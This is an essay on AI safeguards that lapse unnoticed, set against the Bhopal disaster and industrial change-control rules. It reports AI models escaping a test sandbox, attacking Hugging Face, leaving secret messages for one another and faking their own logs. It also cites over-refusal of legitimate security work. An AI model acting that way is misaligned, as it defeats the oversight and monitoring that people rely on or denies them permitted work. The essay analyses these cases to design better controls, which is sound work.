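Small, frequent harms should be easier to learn from, provided somebody measures them. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, and losing a safeguard doubles the rate of harmful answers. If the normal rate is one in 1,000, the daily total rises from 1,000 to 2,000, which an operator could detect within hours. If the normal rate is one in a billion, the operator should expect one case every 500 days instead of one every 1,000, and might not notice the change for years. The comparison with Bhopal therefore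 holds up well for filters against biological weapons, where harmful answers are rare, but is much weaker for safeguards against wrong answers about voting.

People also disagree about what counts as harm from AI, whereas nobody disputed that a cloud of methyl isocyanate was harmful. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how the meaning of "safety" has broadened. In engineering it usually meant protecting health, property and the environment, but in AI it now also covers social injustice, emotional wellbeing and human extinction.

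Even people who draw lessons from the same disasters disagree about which AI harms to focus on. Barkett and colleagues worry about an AI failure too large to recover from, while Kroll and colleagues reject the focus on hypothetical future systems and want attention on people whom AI harms now. An operator who wants to drop a safeguard can therefore often find a respectable argument that the harm it prevents is not a safety matter. This makes safeguards more likely to be lost, and people may disagree about whether removing one was a loss or the correction of a mistake.

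### Safeguards that do harm

Switching off an AI safeguard sometimes corrects a mistake, because the safeguard was too strict. In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while running without their usual filters. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the work involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The models' safeguards blocked it because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on the company's own computers.

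Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that tools which refuse to examine malicious code are dangerous during an attack. His company hosts open models, so it benefits from that conclusion. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a suitable model of their own ready before an incident.

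The problem is older than this attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2%. They refused 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8% of requests to make systems harder to attack.

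The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of those that did not, possibly because attackers often make the same claim. When the researchers removed the mention of permission from the first group, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, and the researchers counted vague answers as refusals, so the figures are a poor guide to current rates. But Hugging Face's experience shows that the problem still existed in July 2026.

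Some safeguards have drawbacks and no measurable benefit. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes tests of several safeguards on 100 harmless requests. The model refused 8 of them with no safeguard and 39 with an added instruction that encouraged it to refuse, yet the instruction blocked nothing harmful. On this evidence, removing that instruction would be an improvement.

Bhopal differs less from AI systems here than it first appears. Shutting off the leaking circulation pumps protected workers but also stopped the cooling. Switching off a safeguard can likewise fix one problem while removing important protection. To judge which effect is larger, an operator needs to know both what the safeguard rightly stops and what it blocks by mistake. The total number of refusals doesn't show this because, as Zhang and colleagues found, the model itself, rather than the safeguard, may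 produce nearly all of them.

### Can one disaster predict anything?

The most serious objection to the comparison is that people remember Bhopal because thousands died there, and the case can't show how many other plants neglected their safeguards and had no accident. Perrow's complaint about accident investigations implies the same problem. Barkett and colleagues accept this about their own cases. They chose disasters with unusually full records, which they say show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure".

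Suppose that 90% of organisations that have a disaster were under heavy production pressure beforehand, but so were 80% of those that never have one. If a company's chance of disaster is 1%, learning that it is under such pressure raises the chance only to about 1.1%. The true percentages are unknown, but drift occurs in many industries, so the figure for organisations without disasters may well be high.

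Despite these differences, the comparison is useful because Bhopal illustrates a mechanism that could also operate at an AI company. Safeguards are likely to lapse where removing one brings immediate relief, its absence has no visible effect, and nobody else has to approve the change. An inspector could look for each of these conditions without waiting for an accident.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) supports part of this reply. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics reject that comparison because nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz argues that an analogy can supply useful concepts and warnings without a close resemblance, and that we also learn from discovering why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good defence of using Bhopal to decide what to look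 for, but a forecast would need evidence from AI companies.

Barkett and colleagues suggest that researchers could get such evidence by going through the successive versions of each developer's safety policy and seeing what came before each change. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety findings, whereas if they are drifting, changes should follow competitors' moves and make the rules more permissive.

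The test is a good idea but would be hard to run. Leading developers release models so often that almost any policy change will come soon after a rival's launch, so researchers would have to compare the timing with what chance alone would produce. They would also have to work out whether a company loosened a rule under pressure or because the rule was blocking people like Hugging Face's investigators.

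## Which procedures would stop a safeguard from being lost unnoticed?

A daily test of every safeguard, on every route into a system, would do the most to stop one from being lost unnoticed, because it works even when nobody knows anything has changed. Hazardous industries also test their safeguards, but many of their rules cover safeguards that someone has decided to switch off, and require approval for the change, a substitute while the safeguard is off, and a time limit. AI operators could copy most of these practices cheaply, and Anthropic's published plans already include some of them.

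### How hazardous industries take a safeguard out of service

Since 1992, a US rule (29 CFR 1910.119) has required chemical plants to formally review changes to any process that involves at least a threshold quantity of a listed chemical. The threshold for MIC is 250 pounds (113 kg), according to eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Tank 610 at Bhopal held about 360 times as much.

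Before a change, the employer must consider the technical reason for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last, and who has to authorise it. The only exception is a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. Guidance attached to the rule counts revised computer programs and altered alarms as changes. It also warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless somebody sets a time limit and checks that it is kept.

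The same regulation covers safeguards that break. Employers must test relief systems, alarms, interlocks and pumps, and record who did each test and the result. They must repair faulty equipment before using it again, unless they keep the plant safe by other means and make the repair promptly. At least every three years, they must also certify that they have checked whether staff follow the procedures.

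Nobody can count the accidents that these reviews have prevented, but some plants evade them. The Institute plant did so before its explosion in 2008, 16 years after the rule took effect.

Cuts to staff and budgets probably escape review more easily than changes to equipment. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, from the American law firm Fisher Phillips, explains that such cuts can also require a review. Its author guesses that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers have read the 2009 government memorandum on this. Bhopal's cuts were of this kind. According to Kok and colleagues, they included shortening safety training from six months to 15 days.

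A bypass permit covers a single safeguard for a short time. The international standard IEC 61511 applies to automatic systems that shut down a process when sensors detect danger. Elliott's *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* quotes its main clauses on bypasses. A plant may keep running with a device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Staff must know how long the bypass may last, and a lock or password must protect the bypass switch. A note suggests limiting how many bypasses can be active at once.

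The time limit comes from a calculation. Suppose a shutdown device breaks once every ten years, and the plant keeps running during the repair:

| Time to repair | Share of the time the device is out of action |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | 0.08% |
| One month | 0.8% |
| One year | 10% |

If the device is meant to fail no more than once in 100 emergencies, a month's delay uses up most of that allowance and a year's delay uses ten times the allowance.

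Engineers usually assume that a failed safety device will be repaired within 72 hours. Ed Marszal, who has helped write the standard, explains on a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis, that this lets a device that fails on a Friday evening wait for Monday's day shift. He recommends treating every bypass as a temporary change, with a risk assessment and approval from instrument engineers, operations staff and managers. If no other device can do the bypassed device's job, a person must do it, with written instructions on what reading to watch, when to act and what to do. Somebody must also check that a person could react in time. If the bypass runs past its time limit, the software emails the people responsible.

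Elliott's employer and Kenexis both sell software for managing bypasses, so they have an interest in stressing the danger. But the Deepwater Horizon's general alarm stayed inhibited for about a year, which shows how long a bypass can last when nothing forces it to end.

Nuclear licences also specify when the plant must stop. eCFR's *Technical specifications* requires each US reactor's licence to contain "limiting conditions for operation", the lowest levels of equipment performance at which the reactor may safely run. If the reactor falls below one, the operator must shut it down or follow a remedy that the licence already permits. The licence also requires regular tests.

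According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), these limits generally require all redundant safety components to be working. If one of two pumps fails, the operator has a set time to restore it or put the plant in a safe condition, even though the other pump could do the job. For faults beyond those it specifically provides for, one plant's licence in the NRC's records requires staff to begin shutting down at once and have the reactor cold within the next 36 hours, unless they can take a permitted corrective measure in time. The time allowed for that measure runs from "initial discovery", so it does not start until someone notices the fault.

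A safeguard was lost unnoticed at Three Mile Island in 1979. Two valves in the emergency water supply were shut, although the plant's operating limits required them to be open. The presidential commission on the accident thought staff had most likely left them shut two days earlier, after a test meant to show that the safeguard worked. Staff found the mistake eight minutes into the accident. The shut valves were not the accident's main cause.

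Stopping can also be dangerous. NRC's *Issue 59* compares shutting down a reactor that has faulty emergency cooling with keeping it running. A shutdown can interrupt the reactor's main water supply, and the reactor would then need the faulty equipment. In the NRC's data, reactors lost that supply about 0.58 times a year, or roughly a 0.5% chance in three days. If a shutdown is more likely than that to interrupt the supply, it may be safer to keep running during a three-day repair. A stop rule therefore has to specify a safe state, and someone has to check that reaching it is safer than continuing to operate.

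Airlines take a more permissive approach because an airliner can safely fly for a while without many of its parts. Each airline's regulator approves a minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order at take-off. Anything else that affects airworthiness must work. The list gives the conditions for flying without each item, including any extra steps for the crew or mechanics, and a deadline for repair. In the United States the standard deadlines are three, ten or 120 days, depending on the item.

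Under a permit of this kind, staff can treat a fault's symptom and miss its cause. Spanair Flight 5022 crashed on take-off from Madrid in August 2008, killing 154 people. As at Detroit in 1987, the crew had not extended the flaps and slats, and the warning did not sound. Shortly before, mechanics had disconnected the heater of an overheating temperature probe, which the list allowed. Spanish investigators suspected that one faulty relay had both overheated the probe and silenced the warning, but they could not prove it.

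### What an AI operator could copy

An AI operator could turn these rules into five controls: a register of safeguards, two-person approval, automatic expiry, a compensating measure and a stop rule. Most published examples come from Anthropic, partly because no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, as The Next Web observed in August 2026.

A register would list every route anyone can use to reach a model, including test platforms and internal tools. For each route, it would list the safeguards that should run there, who is responsible for each one, and when each last passed a test. Keeping the register complete would be harder than writing it, since twenty routes with five safeguards each make only 100 entries.

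Anthropic's nearest equivalent is an inventory of all the software it uses in development and deployment. The inventory was among the plans Anthropic published in October 2024 and keeps on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). It is meant for computer security, and could include a filter's code without showing which routes the filter protects.

Two people should approve any change that turns off a safeguard, loosens it or sends traffic around it, and one of them should work outside the team that wants the change. Under the 2024 plans, more than one person must authorise access to a model's weights, and the security team must review infrastructure changes. A filter's settings deserve similar protection, because someone who can switch off the filter has less need to steal the weights. In August 2026 Anthropic said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with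 weaker protections.

Anthropic has also tried stricter change control in training. In April 2026 it froze, for about a month, all changes to the environments in which its models learn by trial and error. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, wrong settings and rewards that a model could win by cheating. Every repaired environment had to pass a new check before staff could use it again. This is good evidence that a review finds faults that ordinary work leaves in place, though Anthropic admits some flawed environments still got through.

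Automatic expiry should work better for AI than for a chemical plant, because an AI operator's software can switch a filter back on, while Marszal's software can only remind people to restore a device. The operator's software should warn users first, since a filter that returns halfway through a job could also do damage. Anthropic's 2024 plans use temporary access to model weights, and the same method would suit exemptions from filters.

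A compensating measure must address the same danger as the missing safeguard. Anthropic planned to vet partners who needed weaker filters, and called this vetting a "compensating control", which is the engineers' own idea. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, still includes access controls for trusted users exempt from filters. But vetting compensates for a missing filter only if it stops the people the filter was meant to stop. Many of the vendors that hired Anthropic's contractors could not have stopped them.

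A stop rule would state how long a route may run without each safeguard and what happens when that time runs out. The route need not shut down completely. Fable 5 already sends risky requests to a less capable model, and an operator could send all of a route's traffic there while the route's filter was down.

These controls could all appear on one permit. The table shows an invented permit for a security test like those that went wrong in July 2026.

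| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Safeguard and route | Hacking filter, internal test platform |
| Reason for removing it | To measure the model's full hacking ability |
| Danger it normally prevents | Attacks on real systems |
| Compensating measures | No internet access, checked before every run; live monitoring that can end a run |
| Approval | Head of testing, and a security engineer from another team |
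| Expiry | After 72 hours, or when a new model arrives, whichever is sooner |
| Stop rule | End all runs if monitoring fails or a model reaches an outside network |

A permit that expired when a new model arrived would have prompted the UK AI Security Institute to reconsider open internet access sooner. An expiry date alone might not have done so, because AI models can change a great deal before an ordinary permit expires.

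### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's current policy commits it to maintaining its protections against biological weapons without weakening them over time, and to reporting changes in its risk reports. The policy calls for filters at least as robust as the company's first generation, along with red-teaming and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. These measures mostly test how hard a filter is to defeat, and they do not establish that it is running on every route to the model.

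The policy also sets a goal, which Anthropic calls "eyes on everything", of collecting logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for problems. This would help to find unapproved changes. However, Anthropic describes such goals as public targets against which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In it, Anthropic committed to "continually monitor the sufficiency of our safeguards". The contractor gap began that same month. Anthropic could have tested a filter's strength accurately and still have learned nothing from those tests about a route on which the filter did not run.

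Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section for changes to the company's protections since the previous report. The section is useful for recording deliberate changes, but it can't include losses that nobody has noticed.

The stop rule has become weaker. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. An April update clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it.

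That argument is about pausing for a long time while competitors advance. It is much weaker against a rule for a failed filter when the operator can restore the filter or divert the traffic within hours. OpenAI's rule of pausing work if staff cannot dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes is closer to a nuclear operating limit. However, an alarm about a model's behaviour can trigger that rule only if the monitoring is running.

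### Testing every route each day

Suppose an operator has 20 routes and uses a test account to send a known harmful prompt through each one every day, choosing a different prompt each time from a large collection. A filter misses 5% of these prompts when it is working and all of them when it is not.

Zhang and colleagues found that a refusal may come from the model rather than the filter, so the test must check the filter's own record of what it blocked.

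If a single miss triggers an alarm, the operator finds a dead filter within a day, but a working filter gives a false alarm every 20 days on average. With 20 routes, that is one false alarm a day. Waiting for several misses in a row makes false alarms much rarer. For a filter that misses a share *p* of the prompts, the average wait for an alarm is:

- two misses in a row: 1/*p* + 1/*p*² days
- three misses in a row: 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³ days

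With *p* = 0.05, two in a row takes 20 + 400 = 420 days, and three takes 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 days, or about 23 years. The next table gives the average wait on one route, including for filters that are damaged but still partly working.

| Condition of the filter | Share of prompts missed | Two misses in a row | Three misses in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 5% | 420 days | 8,420 days |
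| Weakened | 20% | 30 days | 155 days |
| Badly weakened | 50% | 6 days | 14 days |
| Dead | 100% | 2 days | 3 days |

Across 20 routes, the two-miss rule gives a false alarm about every three weeks and the three-miss rule about every 14 months. If one filter fails each year, staff would get about 18 alarms a year under the two-miss rule, only one of them real, and about two under the three-miss rule, roughly half of them real. The three-miss rule therefore seems better, because people are more likely to act on an alarm that is often right, and it takes only one day longer to detect a failure.

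Either rule would raise an alarm much faster than Anthropic found its contractor gap, which took eleven months. Those platforms handled around 400,000 exchanges a day on average, so with the three-miss rule, about 1.2 million exchanges would have gone unfiltered before the alarm, instead of 133 million.

The operator can also count the misses across all 20 routes each day. If every filter works, an alarm set at five or more misses would give a false alarm only about once every 13 months. It would detect a shared failure, such as a faulty update, on the first day.

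These figures assume that each day's result is independent. If the operator sent the same prompt every day, a healthy filter that missed it once would probably keep missing it and trigger a false alarm within three days. Varying the prompts solves most of this problem, though a filter may still miss whole types of prompt. The test is also poor at detecting a filter that has weakened but not failed. To detect one, the operator would need to send perhaps 100 prompts at a time. A working filter would miss about five and a weakened one about 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

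### Applying the controls to Bhopal and to an AI filter

Bhopal's managers did part of what a management-of-change rule requires. They had a technical reason for shutting off the refrigeration, and they put the change in writing. But the accounts of the shutdown describe no proper study of its effect on safety and no firm date for turning the refrigeration back on. IChemE lists inadequate management of change among the disaster's root causes, citing the refrigeration, the scrubber and the flare.

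A proper review should have found that the temperature alarm would be useless in a warm tank. But a second approval might have added little, because Union Carbide's auditors did not object to the shutdown.

An expiry date would have made the decision to turn off the refrigeration harder to forget. Even if that happened as late as June 1984, a 72-hour permit would have needed at least 50 renewals before the accident. Each renewal would have been a chance to ask about pumps with dual seals. To compensate for the lost refrigeration, the plant could have stored much less MIC or added an alarm that still worked at the higher temperature.

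A rule against making MIC without working refrigeration would probably have helped the most. If the refrigerant was already gone by October, the rule would have prevented that month's production run. In Bloch's account, the cooling worked until staff isolated the leaking pump on 19 October, so they would have had to stop filling tank 610 that day, three days sooner than they did.

But stopping production would not have made the stored MIC safe. The rule would also have had to require staff to use up or destroy the stock by a certain date, and to keep the scrubber and flare working until it was gone. Similarly, under US nuclear rules, when a reactor shuts down for good, its operating limits are replaced with new ones, worked out case by case, rather than simply lapsing.

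An approval rule might not have caught the flag that switched off Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms. The flag was meant for internal use, and a second engineer could reasonably have approved it for that purpose without knowing that contractor traffic also carried it. Automatic expiry would have been more useful, because if the flag had lapsed after 30 days, either the filters would have come back on or somebody would have had to explain why the platforms still needed it.

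A daily test would have found the gap within days if somebody had put the contractor platforms on the register. It is doubtful that anyone would have, since the company's own risk report had overlooked them.

### How the controls fail

A register protects only the routes that somebody has listed, and staff are most likely to omit those they do not regard as ordinary use. The operator therefore needs to check the register against a count of all the answers the models produce. This count should match the number of answers that the filters check, apart from those covered by a current permit. On the contractor platforms, the two numbers would have differed by around 400,000 a day. The count has to come from the developer's computers that run the models, because every answer uses them and the flag had turned off the filters' own logging.

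Without a check of this kind, discovery depends on luck. Anthropic found the break-ins during its security tests only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The Office of Rep. Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems "would ever have caught these incidents". thezvi makes the same objection to Anthropic's broader claim that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misbehaving model. Searching past records is still worthwhile, but it happens after the damage is done.

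People can also renew permits out of habit. Similarly, British companies formally deferred more and more safety-critical maintenance of offshore equipment. Each deferral had some kind of approval, but the equipment still got worse. An operator can make renewal harder by requiring a more senior approver each time, or by refusing a new permit while too many are open. The number of open permits is a useful warning, because a manager may approve each bypass sensibly without seeing how many others there are.

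Developers can also loosen deadlines. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of safety evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy. It then extended the limit to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed and lower-quality tests. The reason is plausible and the three-day delay did little harm, but this is also how a developer would weaken a limit that had become inconvenient. thezvi accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but wants a much higher bar for changes made because something is about to break the rule. A stop rule could set that higher bar by delaying any relaxation until the current case is over.

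Tests lose their value when passing them becomes the aim. Kroll and colleagues warn of organisations that carry out risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk. The offshore fire-damper tests that left out the gas detectors are an example.

An AI team could make the same mistake by sending its test prompts straight to the filter. The filter would pass the test every day even if users' requests never reached it. The prompts have to enter where a user's request enters, with the same settings. Someone other than the filter's developers should choose them, because a filter trained on the test prompts could learn to block them and little else.

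Staff may also dismiss real alarms, as some did at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has since been tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. An alarm should therefore trigger an automatic response, such as diverting the route's traffic to a weaker model after an hour, unless somebody records a reason to cancel it.

The guidance on the US chemical rule recommends an impartial auditor who compares what staff do with what the procedures require. For an AI system, the auditor could switch off a filter for one test account without telling the team, and time how long it takes somebody to notice and restore it.

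## Who can make an operator keep its safeguards on?

An auditor who finds a filter switched off needs someone with the power to get it switched back on. Auditors, union leaders and a journalist all warned about the Bhopal plant, but none of them could stop production, and the people who could did not. AI operators face more outside scrutiny in late 2026 than Union Carbide did in 1984, but no law clearly requires them to disclose that a safeguard was off if no harm followed.

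### The warnings at Bhopal

In May 1982 a team of Union Carbide's own safety experts inspected the plant and listed 61 hazards, 30 of them major, according to Eckerman and Børsen. Ayres and Rohatgi quote a finding that staff cleaned filters without fitting slip blinds, which could be dangerous because valves leaked. The team nevertheless ended its report by saying it had seen nothing that needed immediate correction. Two and a half years later, on the night of the accident, a worker was washing pipes, again without a slip blind.

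Loss Prevention Bulletin reports that a year after the audit, the Indian company stated in an action plan that the faults were "either corrected or in the process of being corrected". Without a follow-up inspection, a fault can remain "in the process of being corrected" indefinitely. Union Carbide audited its American and European plants every year but the others only every second year. An audit on a random day every two years has a one-in-four chance of falling within a six-month lapse, such as the loss of refrigeration from June 1984, and about a one-in-18 chance of falling within the 40 days the scrubber was on standby.

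Workers also complained. Their union distributed 6,000 posters about the dangers, and one leader went on hunger strike at the factory entrance. In 1982 the company sacked the three most active union leaders. In August 1984 another leader complained in writing about polluted air in the plant. The works manager, J. Mukund, replied the same day, telling the union to stop making "vague and general complaints" (quoted in *The Crime of Union Carbide 06* by the survivors' campaigner N. D. Jayaprakash). Mukund had already dismissed a lawyer's formal notice about the danger to people living nearby.

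Rajkumar Keswani's first newspaper warning, in September 1982, was headlined "Please Save This City". Two weeks later he compared Bhopal to the mouth of a volcano. Within days MIC escaped from a broken valve, and nearby residents fled their homes for several hours, according to Jayaprakash's *The Crime of Union Carbide 05*. Keswani published another long warning in a national Hindi daily in June 1984. NDTV reports that the state's chief minister, Arjun Singh, assured the assembly that he had personally inspected the plant and that nothing was wrong.

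The state government had the clearest legal power to intervene. India's Factories Act of 1948 already let inspectors ban the use of machinery that posed an imminent danger. But Madhya Pradesh had 15 inspectors for 8,000 factories, and only two were based in Bhopal. According to Ayres and Rohatgi, each was supposed to visit more than 400 factories in 200 working days, travelling by public transport. The inspectors considered Union Carbide's plant a model of safety compared with some others. After a fatal accident there, the state commissioned a report from a local chemist, but the labour minister later denied having seen it.

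Most of the people who knew about the faults therefore couldn't stop the plant, and the inspectors who could stop it knew too little about them. Union Carbide had both the power and the knowledge, because it owned 50.9% of the Indian company and had its own experts' findings. It could have ordered the plant to stop making MIC until somebody had confirmed the repairs, but it accepted a written assurance instead.

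### What changed in the law after 1984

India's Environment (Protection) Act of 1986 allowed the central government to close a dangerous factory or cut off its electricity and water. A 1987 amendment to the Factories Act gave workers in hazardous industries the right to warn managers of an imminent danger. A manager who disagrees has to refer the question to an inspector, whose decision is final. Bhopal's union had no right this strong, but workers still cannot stop the process themselves. Since 1991, companies that handle hazardous substances have had to carry insurance that pays accident victims without proof of fault.

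A 1986 US law required companies to tell local emergency planners which dangerous chemicals they held. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act created the Chemical Safety Board and led to the 1992 rule on management of change. The board investigates accidents and publishes its findings, but it cannot fine a company or close a plant.

European countries already had a directive on major industrial hazards, named after a 1976 dioxin release at Seveso in Italy, and they tightened it in 1987, after Bhopal. Since the 1996 version, governments have had to prohibit a plant from operating if its measures to prevent major accidents are seriously deficient. An inspector's finding can therefore oblige a government to stop the work before anyone is hurt.

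It is hard to say how many accidents these laws have prevented. The 1992 rule did not prevent the explosion at Institute in 2008, but the scrutiny that followed led Bayer to announce in 2009 that it would cut its stock of MIC there by 80%, and to give up making the chemical at the plant in 2011. The record in India looks worse. Muralidhar (2004) called Bhopal a symbol of the failure of the legal system, and IPS's *Bhopal Cloud Hovers Over Industrial Safety in India* (2015) still described it as a lesson on the need for stronger safety regulation. These judgements don't measure accidents, but they suggest that new statutes did not fix the enforcement that had failed in Bhopal.

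### Staff who can stop the work

Barkett and colleagues recommend that AI companies give safety staff the authority to delay or halt a release. They say that managers under pressure to ship should not be able to overrule the safety staff, and that companies should answer safety objections in writing. At NASA, by contrast, safety engineers reported to the managers who were under pressure to launch.

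AI developers sometimes pause their own work. OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped a test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also paused some internal work on Astra. These pauses show that a developer can stop when its leaders agree, but not that a safety engineer could force a stop against the leaders' wishes. Authority to stop is also of little use if the people who hold it misjudge the danger. The on-call staff who looked into OpenAI's alert in June 2026 advised that the test could continue.

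OpenAI's oversight has some legal backing. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, it signed a binding agreement to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico story summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). An official can enforce such an agreement. Companies can rewrite voluntary promises, and according to a safety index from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in certain circumstances.

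### Staff who report

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company and bars retaliation against those who report serious dangers. Union leaders at Bhopal lost their jobs for raising such concerns.

The special protection covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the filters might qualify. The contractors on Anthropic's unfiltered platforms probably would not, although they were well placed to notice that the model was answering questions it should have refused. An operator could extend the same channel to contractors and customers without waiting for a new law.

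### Contracts between developers and deployers

Contracts can give one company power over another's safeguards. For example, Microsoft requires customers to get its approval before switching off certain filters, and it can refuse. Anthropic asks outside testers to commit to isolation and live monitoring, which could give it similar power if it made access to unreleased models depend on that commitment.

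The developer may not check whether a large deployer has kept its promises, because it also wants the deployer's money. The deployer usually has no right to inspect the developer's own filters. A better contract would require each side to tell the other when a safeguard fails.

European law may make deployers more careful about altering a system. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a deployer that substantially modifies someone else's system, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, takes on the developer's legal duties. Removing a safeguard that the original safety assessment relied on could plausibly count as a substantial modification, depending on the case.

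### Outside audit

The research organisation METR independently investigated OpenAI's July incident. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. An outside audit can uncover this kind of detail, which matters for safeguards because an operator that relies on logs needs to know whether a model can falsify them.

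METR investigated after the damage, whereas a regular audit would look for missing safeguards beforehand. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026 and show the attorney general the full report on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the July incident.

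The 1982 audit at Bhopal is a warning against relying on audits alone. The auditors knew the industry and found real faults, but they worked for the owner and recommended no halt. Barkett and colleagues want AI evaluators who do not depend on the developer for access or money and who may publish their findings. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board. The board cannot order a halt, so an AI version would still need a regulator to act on its findings.

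### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits can make operators pay for neglecting a safeguard, but a company that expects to pay little, and late, has only a weak financial reason to maintain its safeguards. After Bhopal, Union Carbide settled for $470 million. Loss Prevention Bulletin puts the average at $818 for each of 574,304 recognised claims, with nothing set aside to clean up the site. Payment took decades, and the victims had to prove their injuries.

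Adam Raine's family is suing over a change in ChatGPT's safeguards. In such a case, courts can force a company to hand over internal records, which may reveal who approved the change and why. But somebody has to be harmed first and connect the harm to the safeguard, so nobody will sue over a missing biological filter if no attacker found the gap.

An operator can be fined even if no one was harmed, but small fines deter little. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The large developers it covers have annual revenue of at least $500 million, so one maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and bad publicity would probably hurt them more. If a lapse had a one-in-ten chance of coming to light, the expected fine would be $100,000, less than it costs to employ one engineer.

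Insurers could refuse to cover an operator that cannot prove its filters are running, but there is little sign that they do this for AI yet. The reinsurance company Perrow describes cut its inspectors, so insurers may not start.

### What European law requires after release

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit scoring. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to most such systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

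From then on, a deployer must follow the developer's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must suspend use and tell the developer and the authorities. This stop-work rule applies even if no one has been injured. Because it refers to use as instructed, it fits less well when a deployer has ignored the instructions by turning off a safeguard, although that deployer would be breaking its other duties.

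Developers of high-risk systems must keep monitoring them after sale and correct any that do not comply with the rules, if necessary by withdrawing or disabling them. A developer that learns its system presents a risk must tell the authorities immediately. But an ordinary chatbot or coding agent is usually not high-risk, so these rules would not cover most of the lapses at AI companies described so far.

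Separate rules for general-purpose models have been in force since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is a far more serious threat than California's. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million.

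The EU's code of practice explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI have signed. The European Parliament's briefing notes that following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following an official technical standard would. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked for such standards for general-purpose models.

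Signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable, and must update it if something materially undermines that reasoning. Discovering that a filter had been off for eleven months could well require an update, even if no harm resulted. But the developer is the first to judge whether an update is needed, and the update goes to the regulator, not the public.

### Did California's law cover OpenAI's July incident?

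California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, but within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill lists four kinds of incident, and the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, requires no injury. KQED omitted this kind when it reported that the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

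Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine whether the break-in at Hugging Face fits that fourth category. Three things must all be true:

- The model used deceptive techniques against the developer to get round its controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.
- It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

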